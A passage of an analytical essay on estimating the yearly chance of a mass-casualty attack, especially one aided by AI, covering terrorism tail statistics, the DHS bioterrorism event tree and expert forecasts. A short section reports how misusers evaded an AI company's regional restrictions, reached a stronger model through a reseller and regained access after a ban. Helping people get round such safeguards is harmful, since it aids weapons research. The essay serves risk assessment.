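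A simple version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, the chance that any one of these kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of attacks that large among the 994 is therefore 0.38, so the chance of at least one over the 40 years is about 32%.

Clauset and Woodard's full method also allows for uncertainty in the fit by using the bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples from the data with replacement, fitted the tail to each, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They then did the same with two other distributions, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than any power law but can look much like one over a limited range.

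| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point refitted each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Standard statistical tests could not tell the three distributions apart. Clauset and Woodard declined to average them, partly because an average can hide how little anyone knows about the shape of the tail. They concluded that the historical chance of an attack of that size was roughly 11–35%, so it is not an outlier. This seems well supported, since even the lowest estimate is far from zero, but it is a modest conclusion about an attack that had already happened. The distributions already differ by a factor of three at 2,749 deaths, and the gap must eventually widen at higher death tolls, where the data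 cannot show which distribution is right.

The journal published the study with replies from other statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) objected that the method for choosing where the tail starts can favour fitting middle-sized attacks over fitting the largest, which are the ones that matter. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a bombing or other explosive attack as deadly as 11 September at 37% over the 40 years. When Mohler fitted a separate line to the 43 explosive attacks with more than 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%. He conceded that 43 attacks may be too few to fit a tail. The analyst therefore has to either include smaller attacks that may distort the estimate or exclude them and risk having too little data.

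Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the uncertainty ranges by running Clauset and Woodard's program 1,000 times on artificial data with a known true probability and counting how often the 90% interval contained it. The interval did so about 90% of the time, as it should, in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One failure came from fixing the starting point in advance. The other came from data that deviated slightly from a power law, which led the program to fit tails that were too heavy. The intervals in the table may therefore be too narrow, especially those with a fixed starting point.

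The reference class problem also applies here, even with 13,274 attacks, because an analyst could defend any of the following sets as the relevant one. For international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of about 1.9 and a chance of 48%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the chance was 3% when they used a program to choose where the tail started and 23% when they fixed the start at 10 deaths. For chemical and biological attacks, it was 2%, with an interval from 0 to 9%, because such attacks have been rare at every size. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%.

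### From 3,000 deaths to 100,000

Suppose an attack with at least 3,000 deaths has a yearly chance of 1%, close to what Clauset and Woodard's power law implies. The feared attack, with at least 100,000 deaths, is about 33 times as deadly. The regulator finds its yearly chance by multiplying 1% by (100,000/3,000)^−(α − 1), where α is the power law's exponent.

| Exponent | How many times rarer than an attack with 3,000 deaths | Yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths |
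|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 67 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 2.4 | 135 | 1 in 13,500 |
| 2.6 | 273 | 1 in 27,000 |

A model that doubles the chance of an attack adds an amount equal to the baseline, so it exceeds the limit with an exponent of 2.2 but not with 2.4 or 2.6. We can't tell from the data which exponent is right. Even an exponent of 2.3, which is within the margin of 0.1 that Clauset and Woodard report, gives 1 in 9,500, just over the limit. When they re-estimated the starting point for each sample, 15% of the fits started at 4 or 5 deaths, and those fits had an average exponent of about 2.2.

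All three baselines are far below the 0.6% and 1.2% that came from counting quiet years. They are lower only because of the assumption that one curve describes attacks with anywhere from ten to 100,000 deaths. Apart from 11 September, the largest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data killed about 500 people, so the curve has to hold for attacks 200 times larger than almost any used to fit it.

A power law fitted to past attacks may not hold for the largest ones. Mohler asked whether attacks with knives or firearms could ever kill 10,000 or 100,000 people. If they could not, their death tolls have an upper limit, and a power law fitted to them overstates the chance of the largest attacks. The curve could also understate that chance. A contagious disease spreads after the attacker has stopped acting, so its death toll may have little to do with the pattern of bombings. An attack that killed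 100,000 people would probably be of a type that has almost no influence on the fitted curve.

I therefore read the table as a sensitivity test. Changing the exponent by 0.4 shifts the estimate by a factor of four, and this does not account for the chance that the curve is the wrong shape.

### When an average misleads

A heavy tail also distorts averages. An analyst who averaged thirty years of records for the rare risk in the earlier invented table would usually underestimate its expected harm by at least half, because the records would almost certainly not include the largest event.

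Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make this argument about war. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, mostly wars but also some mass killings by governments. The tail of the death tolls was so heavy that the average appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the death tolls with a function that leaves most wars almost unchanged but stretches the scale near the world's population, so that the maximum becomes infinite. They fitted a heavy tail to the transformed figures and converted the result back into deaths.

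Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with tolls scaled to the 2015 world population, the plain average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the plain average. Old death tolls are unreliable, and the figure of 13 million deaths for one rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. But when they repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the tail stayed too heavy for a finite average more than 99% of the time. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the conclusion that plain averages understate the risk of war.

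Whether a power law has a finite average depends on its exponent. If the tail is divided into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000 and so on, then with an exponent of 2.4 each band contributes about 40% as many expected deaths as the band below it, and the total is finite. With an exponent of 2, every band contributes the same amount, so the total grows without limit. It also does so with an exponent below 2, where each band contributes more than the last. The wars Cirillo and Taleb studied fall in this range, with an exponent of about 1.7.

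The average death toll is finite for all terrorist attacks, which have an exponent of 2.4. For international attacks, with an exponent of 1.93, it is finite only if the analyst sets a maximum. If the tail starts at one death, the average international attack kills about 22 people with a maximum of 1 million deaths, and about 52 with a maximum of 8 billion. The regulator's limit doesn't require a maximum, because the chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths is well defined even when the average is not. But a regulator who weighs costs against benefits needs to estimate the expected harm, which depends heavily on the maximum assumed.

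### When the base rate changes

All these methods assume that the process behind past attacks will continue. Clauset and Woodard write that it would be foolish to believe this in a very strong sense, though they found a similar level of risk using only data from before 11 September 2001. Gill (2013), in another reply, doubts that terrorism from 1968 to 2007 was one stable process. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while Eastern Europe had almost no terrorism until the Soviet Union collapsed.

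The number of attacks also varies widely. In Clauset and Woodard's data it rose from 180 deadly attacks in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They used a power law to forecast the chance of another attack between 2012 and 2021 as deadly as that of 11 September. The chance was 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if there were 2,000 and 94% if there were 10,000. Mohler noted that uncertainty about the number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of distribution did.

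White (2013) uses assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the problem. In 1864 there had been none, so a forecaster who relied on the record would have expected none in the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

New technology is a particular reason to expect change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". If the analyst treats only the four years or so since AI chatbots came into wide use as a guide to the future, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of an attack rises from 3.7% to 53%, and Laplace's rule gives 17%. These figures are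 far too high, because the calculation ignores what is known about how hard such attacks are. But using all 80 years assumes that the new technology makes no difference.

It would take far too long to detect a change in the risk of an attack from the record alone. If the chance rose tenfold tomorrow, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, the average wait for the first attack would still be 1,000 years. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about claims that war has declined. Wars with at least 5 million deaths have occurred about 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals, so about sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline.

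### Plots, failures and misuse reports

Counting plots and failed attempts, which are more common than successful attacks, helps less with the shortage of data than one might expect. Suppose there had been 20 serious attempts in 80 years to kill 100,000 people, and all had failed. The attempt rate would be one every four years, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds would be 14%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 3.5% a year, almost the same as the 3.7% from counting only the years without a successful attack. With 40 failed attempts, the attempt rate would double and the bound on each attempt would fall by about half, so the product would hardly change.

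Failed attempts are useful mainly for showing where attackers got stuck. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. This is decent evidence that the technical steps were hard in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the future, because an AI model might provide expert help with those steps. An assessor who uses Aum to argue for a low baseline should also ask whether the model would have helped Aum past the point where it failed.

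The record of attempts is also incomplete and hard to correct. Gill points out that terrorism databases mostly contain attacks that took place. Groups cancel or change their plans, and governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities therefore depend on past efforts at prevention. If the police stopped half of all large plots between 1968 and 2007, the fitted curve reflects that success and would underestimate the frequency of large attacks in a future where the police stopped a smaller share.

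AI companies have a new kind of evidence because they can see some of what people ask their models to do. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The primary source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three cases involved research on viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. Several had links to state-supported research, and the users had got around the company's regional restrictions.

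Counting these five cases as attempted attacks would be a serious mistake. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked actors who evade its controls are doing research with both peaceful and harmful uses, not as a sign that a biological attack aided by Claude is close. Five cases in about eight months is a rate of about 7.5 a year. The invented event tree put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 20 a year, so counting every case as an attempt would raise the baseline 150-fold, from 1 in 20,000 to 150 in 20,000.

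The five cases also can't be used to estimate a rate of suspicious research, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and knows of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company to compare them with. The closest thing to a systematic count is a search of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The number of people doing similar work with other companies' models, or with models on their own computers, is unknown.

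The cases are more informative about safeguards. In one, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters did not block it, because the subject had legitimate uses and the proposal aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic banned the operator of a third service, who regained access within days and later used other developers' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. An assessor would therefore underestimate the risk by assuming that a refusal or a ban ends an attempt. Attributing everything users go on to do to the new model, however, would overestimate how much risk it adds.

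## Building an estimate from the steps of an attack

There is no record of an attack that killed 100,000 people, but there is some evidence about the steps that would lead to one. Police know roughly how often they intercept plots, and scientists know how often a difficult procedure fails. An event tree combines such evidence into an estimate. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built a very large event tree for its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, but the assessment's reviewers disputed whether the method is suitable at all for modeling attackers.

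### The 2006 assessment

A 2004 presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. Officials asked for a ranking of biological agents by risk. The assessment covered 28 agents, 27 of them natural pathogens and one engineered, according to Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

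The tree's 17 stages followed an attack from start to finish. Twelve were choices by the attackers, such as how often to attack and what kind of target to pick. The other five were points where defenders might detect or stop the attackers. Analysts ran the tree separately for each agent, and the number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 to 192,928 per agent, according to the National Academies.

The probabilities came from experts, most of whom worked for Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that carried out the assessment. For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an average value and gave some indication of the range around it. A computer then drew 500 versions of each tree from these ranges and combined them with estimates of the number of deaths.

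A typical scenario killed tens of thousands of people or more and had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, given that the attackers used that agent. Parnell and his co-authors, who had all served on the committee that reviewed the assessment, object that multiplying so many small probabilities hides the danger. They imagine experts before 11 September 2001 assigning small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and to the use of aircraft as weapons, then dismissing the product as insignificant.

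I think this objection is weaker than it sounds. Any scenario described in full detail is improbable, but the risk is the sum of the probabilities of all such scenarios. A hundred thousand scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, add up to 1 in 100,000. The tiny probability of one path is misleading only if someone looks at that path alone or forgets that the tree may be missing others.

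The final product was a ranking, for which DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so the average risks added up to 1. Judgements about the attackers' preferences strongly influenced the result, since the experts estimated an 80% chance that attackers would choose one of three agents.

### The review and the department's reply

In 2008 a National Research Council committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the deficiencies in it. DHS (2008) had already replied in writing to a draft of the committee's report, complaining that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

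The committee objected strongly to reporting only shares of the total. If better detection and medical care cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the assessment's figures would change. DHS answered that White House officials had wanted relative risk, and that restoring the absolute figures would take "a 'push of a button'". Relative risk is enough for deciding which of two vaccines to develop first, but it doesn't help with deciding how much to spend on vaccines overall.

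The committee also found a mathematical error in how DHS handled repeated attacks. If each further attack evades the defenders with probability *q*, the expected number of attacks once the first has succeeded, including the first, is 1/(1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.9, that is 10. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and the department's attempted correction gave 91. DHS accepted the mistake but said that it cancelled out when analysts divided by the total, and that it would have changed the absolute risk only by a factor of two. The error would not cancel out for a regulator with an absolute limit, and a factor of two can decide whether a model passes.

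Both sides were partly right on a third point, whether to ask experts for a range around each probability. The committee considered this pointless because the average risk depends only on the average probabilities. DHS replied that without the ranges officials would have taken the ranking as exact. Averages are enough for a single step, but over several steps they are enough only if the errors at different steps are unrelated. The errors were unrelated in the DHS tree because the computer drew each value independently. In reality, an expert who underestimates attackers at one step may well underestimate them at the next.

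DHS disputed some of the other criticisms. The committee had called the department's model of how disease spreads too complex for the available data, but DHS said that model was planned for the 2008 edition and that the 2006 assessment had used a model of that type for only six contagious agents. DHS also said that a simpler scoring exercise had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two exercises relied on different judgements. Parnell and colleagues wrote later in 2008 that nothing in the new edition would have changed the committee's assessment of the method.

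### How errors multiply

Suppose one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and it must complete five steps, each with a 0.1 probability of success. The chance that the attack succeeds is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If each probability is 0.2 instead, the chance is 1 in 3,125, which is 32 times as high.

An AI model that doubled every probability would add 31 in 100,000 to the annual risk, about three times the regulator's limit. But the experts could have misjudged the steps by that much before the model existed. Estimating 10% when the true probability is 20% is a small mistake by most standards, and few experts could tell the two apart for something they have never seen.

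Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of the five estimates is equally likely to be half or double the true value. Of the 32 possible combinations, 20 make the product wrong by a factor of 2, 10 by a factor of 8 and 2 by a factor of 32. If the experts share a bias that pushes all five estimates in the same direction, nothing cancels and the product is always wrong by a factor of 32.

Errors in the estimated probabilities compound as the chain gets longer. Doubling the probability at each of 17 steps would multiply the result by 131,072. Splitting a step into smaller ones therefore helps only if there is better evidence about the parts than about the whole. The committee advised DHS to merge stages wherever it could without losing realism, partly to reduce the number of judgements needed.

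### When the same attackers clear every step

Multiplying the average probabilities for each step can give a badly wrong estimate even when every average is correct. Suppose 1% of attackers are highly skilled and clear each of the five steps with probability 0.8, while the other 99% clear each step with probability 0.093. The average probability of clearing each step is then 0.1, and multiplying the five averages again gives 1 in 100,000.

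The true figure is about 1 in 300. A skilled attacker completes all five steps with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Since 1% of attackers are skilled, they contribute 0.33%, and unskilled attackers add almost nothing. The product of the averages is too low by a factor of more than 300, even though each average is correct.

The table follows the attackers through the chain.

| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Chance that someone who reaches it clears it |
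|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 79% |

Unskilled attackers drop out early, so almost everyone who reaches the last step is skilled. An event tree should use the figures in the right-hand column, because each probability is conditional on completing the steps before it. Multiplying them gives the correct 1 in 300. The mistake comes from asking an expert how hard step 4 is for attackers in general instead of how hard it is for those who have already completed the first three steps.

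Steps depend on one another, so DHS let the probabilities at most stages of its tree vary with some of the earlier choices. This required more than 5,000 judgements for each agent. Allowing for skill takes fewer judgements if the analyst divides attackers into a few types, calculates a separate chain for each and adds the results. The analyst then has to estimate how many attackers are of each type, and the final estimate depends heavily on the rarest type.

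The regulator needs to know who gains from the AI model as well as how much. Suppose the model turns another 1% of attackers into skilled ones. The average chance of success at each step rises only from 10% to 10.7%. With one attempt a year, an analyst who multiplies the averages finds an added chance of about 4 in a million, well under the limit. The true added chance is about 33 in 10,000, which is 33 times the limit. An analyst can make the same mistake with the short formula of Anterola and colleagues, which multiplies attempts, success and harm, by filling it in with averages over all attackers.

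### More than one way through a step

An estimate also tends to be too low if it assumes only one route through each step. Suppose that attackers can clear the third of the five steps by any of three routes, each of which works with probability 0.1. If they can try all three and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. The estimate for the whole chain is then 2.7 times as high. With three such routes at every step, it would be 146 times as high, or about 1 in 700.

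The size of the increase depends on what the attackers can do. A group that has time for only one route, and can't tell which will work, still has a 10% chance of success. A group that can find out beforehand which routes work has the full 27% chance, even if it tries only one. Advice on which route to choose can therefore raise the chance of success as much as extra attempts would, so the regulator should assess whether an AI model helps people choose a route as well as carry one out.

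Independence can also fail here, with the opposite effect. If all three routes require the same scarce skill, a group that fails on one will probably fail on the others, so the extra routes add little to its chance of success.

Analysts can add a branch for routes they haven't thought of, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but they are likely to assign it too little probability to cover the routes that later emerge. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* calls this tendency "catch-all underestimation bias." Red teaming, in which people play the part of the attackers, can uncover some missing routes. The committee recommended it to DHS as an inexpensive check, but finding a route does not show how likely anyone is to use it.

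### When attackers adapt

Suppose 80% of attackers take a route that succeeds with probability 0.5, and 20% take one that succeeds with probability 0.4. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.40 + 0.08, or 48%. A safeguard then closes the first route completely. In a tree with fixed probabilities, only the 8% from the second route remains, so the safeguard seems to cut the risk by 83%. If everyone who would have used the first route switches to the second, the chance of success is 40%, and the real reduction is 17%. If half of them switch and the rest give up, the reduction is 50%.

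An AI company's safeguards may close only one of several routes. The operator Anthropic banned, for example, later took his requests to other developers' models. An assessor who estimates a safeguard's benefit from the share of people currently using the route it closes will get the highest of these three figures, which may not be the right one.

The committee's main objection to the DHS assessment was that its probabilities were fixed. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than believed, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that attackers would choose that agent would stay the same. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate attackers' choices from their aims and options instead of relying on experts' probabilities. DHS replied that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their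 probabilities. This may be true, but an analyst's judgement about today's attackers does not show how they would respond to a new defence.

The argument resumed after Ezell and colleagues defended event trees in 2010. They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk, and saw no fundamental difference between conditioning a probability on present knowledge for terrorism and doing so for a natural hazard. Their case covered only estimates made for current defences. Neither side was neutral, since one of Ezell's co-authors had managed the assessment for DHS, and Gerald Brown, who led the criticism of their article, had sat on the review committee.

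Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attackers see the ranking, avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and choose the third. The top-ranked attacks therefore never happen, whatever ranking the experts produce. The example assumes that attackers know the ranking. The DHS assessment was classified, but a regulator who published the reasons for approving an AI model would tell attackers which weaknesses the assessors had found.

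A second example applies even if the assessment is secret. The defender has records of two types of attack, A and B, and can afford to strengthen the defences against only one. The attackers also know which of their members were skilled.

| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
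| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, but the attackers have mostly used their less skilled members for B. The defender, who sees only the bottom row, therefore concludes that A is four times as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers move to B, their success rate roughly doubles.

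Ezell and Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

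Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but their examples show only that a tree can mislead, not how often it does. A tree can still be used in the narrower way that Ezell and colleagues defended, to judge which threats look largest under present defences. It is much less suitable for choosing a defence, because the choice changes the probabilities it was based on. Releasing an AI model also changes the probabilities, so the regulator needs one tree for the world without the model and another for the world with it. For the second tree, the regulator has to reconsider what attackers would attempt and by which route.

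### Putting the attacker's choice into the model

An attacker-defender model replaces probabilities for the attacker's decisions with a decision rule, usually that the attacker picks whatever does the most damage. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three versions. The simplest keeps the event tree but lets the attacker choose the most damaging branch at each decision. Another uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

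Brown, Carlyle and Wood worked out the remaining, three-move version in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*. The defender first buys defences too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack with the highest expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever responses the earlier purchases allow. The table gives part of their numerical example, with damage measured in arbitrary units before any response to the attack.

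| Defence bought | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First option | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Second option | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the defender can afford only one option, and experts give attack 2 a probability of 80% and the others 10% each. The expected damage is 5.7 with the first option and 7.7 with the second, so the defender buys the first. An attacker who sees this switches to attack 1 and does 10 units of damage, the same as if the defender had bought nothing. In the attacker-defender model, the second option is best because it limits the damage to 8. When Brown and colleagues include the response after the attack, the damage falls to 6.5.

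The model doesn't require guessing which attack is most likely, but it makes the strong assumption that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. The committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support, and argued that if attackers want something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. Some attackers do have other aims, such as the Rajneesh followers in Oregon, who wanted to keep voters at home. Within the model, planning only for the most destructive attacker protects the defender from losses worse than predicted, but the defender may spend heavily against attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

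DHS objected more to what the models assume attackers know. To choose the most damaging attack, an attacker must know which early decisions will lead to the most deaths. The department pointed out that even the US government, after a decade of work on such predictions, could not always get them right. A realistic model would need to use the consequences attackers expect, and there is even less data on their expectations than on their actions. I think this was a good objection in 2008, but it becomes weaker if AI models can give attackers expert advice on which options would work.

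Brown and Cox illustrate how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if undefended. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. An attacker with no further information chooses B, so concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 lives and splitting the defences saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and falls back on A when it won't, splitting becomes the better choice and saves an expected 576,000. The defender has the same information about the two attacks in both cases.

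Brown and Cox add that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. An attacker who can check both options will find 28% of the time that neither works, and will not attack. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Brown and Cox call this the case with the lowest risk to the defender, which is true only of the risk of an attempt. The regulator's limit applies to successful attacks, so an AI model whose answers led some attackers to drop hopeless plans could still increase the risk.

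An attacker-defender model also cannot produce the yearly figure that the regulator needs, because it estimates how bad an attack could be if someone competent chose the best option, not how often anyone will try. The committee advised DHS to delete the stage of the tree that dealt with the frequency of attacks, calling it a "distracting embellishment". That advice makes sense for dividing up a defence budget, but the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year requires a frequency. The regulator could still use the model for one part of the tree, by assuming that attackers who find one route closed always take the next best. In the example of the two routes, this means counting on a reduction of only 17%, though the actual reduction could be larger.

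Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two approaches; *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The analyst models the attacker's decision without assuming, as standard game theory does, that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Instead, the analyst assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and uses them to calculate how likely each choice is. If a defence changes, the attacker's choices in the model change too. But probabilities for an attacker's aims and knowledge are no easier to find in the historical record than the ones they replace, so most must again come from experts.

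## Asking experts and forecasters for the number

Elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from experts or forecasters. Analysts need it for every event-tree branch that lacks data. A regulator can also use it to ask directly for the final number, which is the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, with and without the new AI model. Several panels have answered similar questions since 2022, and some of their shorter-term forecasts can already be checked against events.

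### How an elicitation works

The organisers first define the event precisely enough that nobody could dispute afterwards whether it had happened. The regulator would have to specify whether accidents and attacks by governments count, and how soon after the attack a death must occur to be included. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recommend that a friendly expert help define the terms and test the questions before the panel sees them.

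The organisers then choose the panel. Booker and colleagues define an expert as someone whose peers recognise their knowledge and experience, and warn against inviting only people the organisers already know. They also recommend that each expert answer only questions in their own field. Jackson and colleagues list two other sources of estimates: people who are good at forecasting in general, and language models that simulate experts. Some participants at the workshop they describe were wary of simulated experts because there is little evidence that their estimates are valid. The best-known general forecasters are superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, mostly about near-term politics and economics.

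Each panel member gives a best estimate and a range, such as a low and a high value that they are 90% sure the true number lies between. People tend to make these ranges too narrow. Organisers often ask for the low and high values first, because people who give a best estimate first tend to stay close to it.

In the Delphi method, panel members then read one another's answers and reasons, usually without names attached, and revise their own. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a more elaborate version in which participants forecast alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote down the best arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. Williams, who described the tournament's results on biological risk, notes that the organisers kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of this process. They feared that written arguments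 would spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions without giving reasons. The regulator could instead let a small panel with security clearance exchange reasons in private, but outsiders could not check them.

The last step is to pool the answers into a single figure, and the choice of method can change the result a great deal.

### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, published what it called the largest study yet of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The study's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused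 epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The panel then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI reached a stated level of ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Several other abilities produced a similar rise, and the superforecasters' results were much the same.

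According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second of the thirteen levels.

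The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is an increase of 120 in 10,000, or 120 times the regulator's limit. Even the rise to 0.4% with safeguards is ten times the limit. But these figures do not measure what the regulator needs, because human-caused epidemics include those started by laboratory accidents, and the scenarios were about AI in general rather than one new model. A conditional forecast also reflects more than the effect of its condition. If AI matched virologists by early 2026, it would also have advanced quickly in many other ways, and an expert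 might raise the estimate because of all of them.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was about 1.5% once AI had passed the test. But the institute asked another panel a similar question at least four months after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%. The two panels may have held different views. Or the experts in the first study may have treated the test as a sign of a distant and much more dangerous world, and would have given it less weight after learning how soon AI passed it. A regulator who plans to act on a conditional forecast should therefore ask the panel again when the condition is met.

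### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The second panel had 77 members, and this time the researchers could compare some of its forecasts with a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel to predict the results of a randomised trial. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The panel predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

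| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least. Virologists may find it hard to imagine how a beginner struggles with tasks that they do routinely. The ranking is uncertain, because none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the answers, the order stayed the same in just over three-quarters of the samples. All three groups expected AI to help, but in the trial it made no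 significant difference.

The same respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the quartiles were 0.01% and 0.725%, which still differ by a factor of more than 70. Relying only on the trial's best forecasters would therefore have left the regulator with most of the disagreement.

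Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result. Most had expected far more novices to succeed with AI than actually did, but 30 of the 65 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small revision is defensible, because accidents, governments and trained scientists could all cause an outbreak whether or not AI helps novices. The respondents also reacted only moderately to an imagined trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, giving a median estimate of 0.7%.

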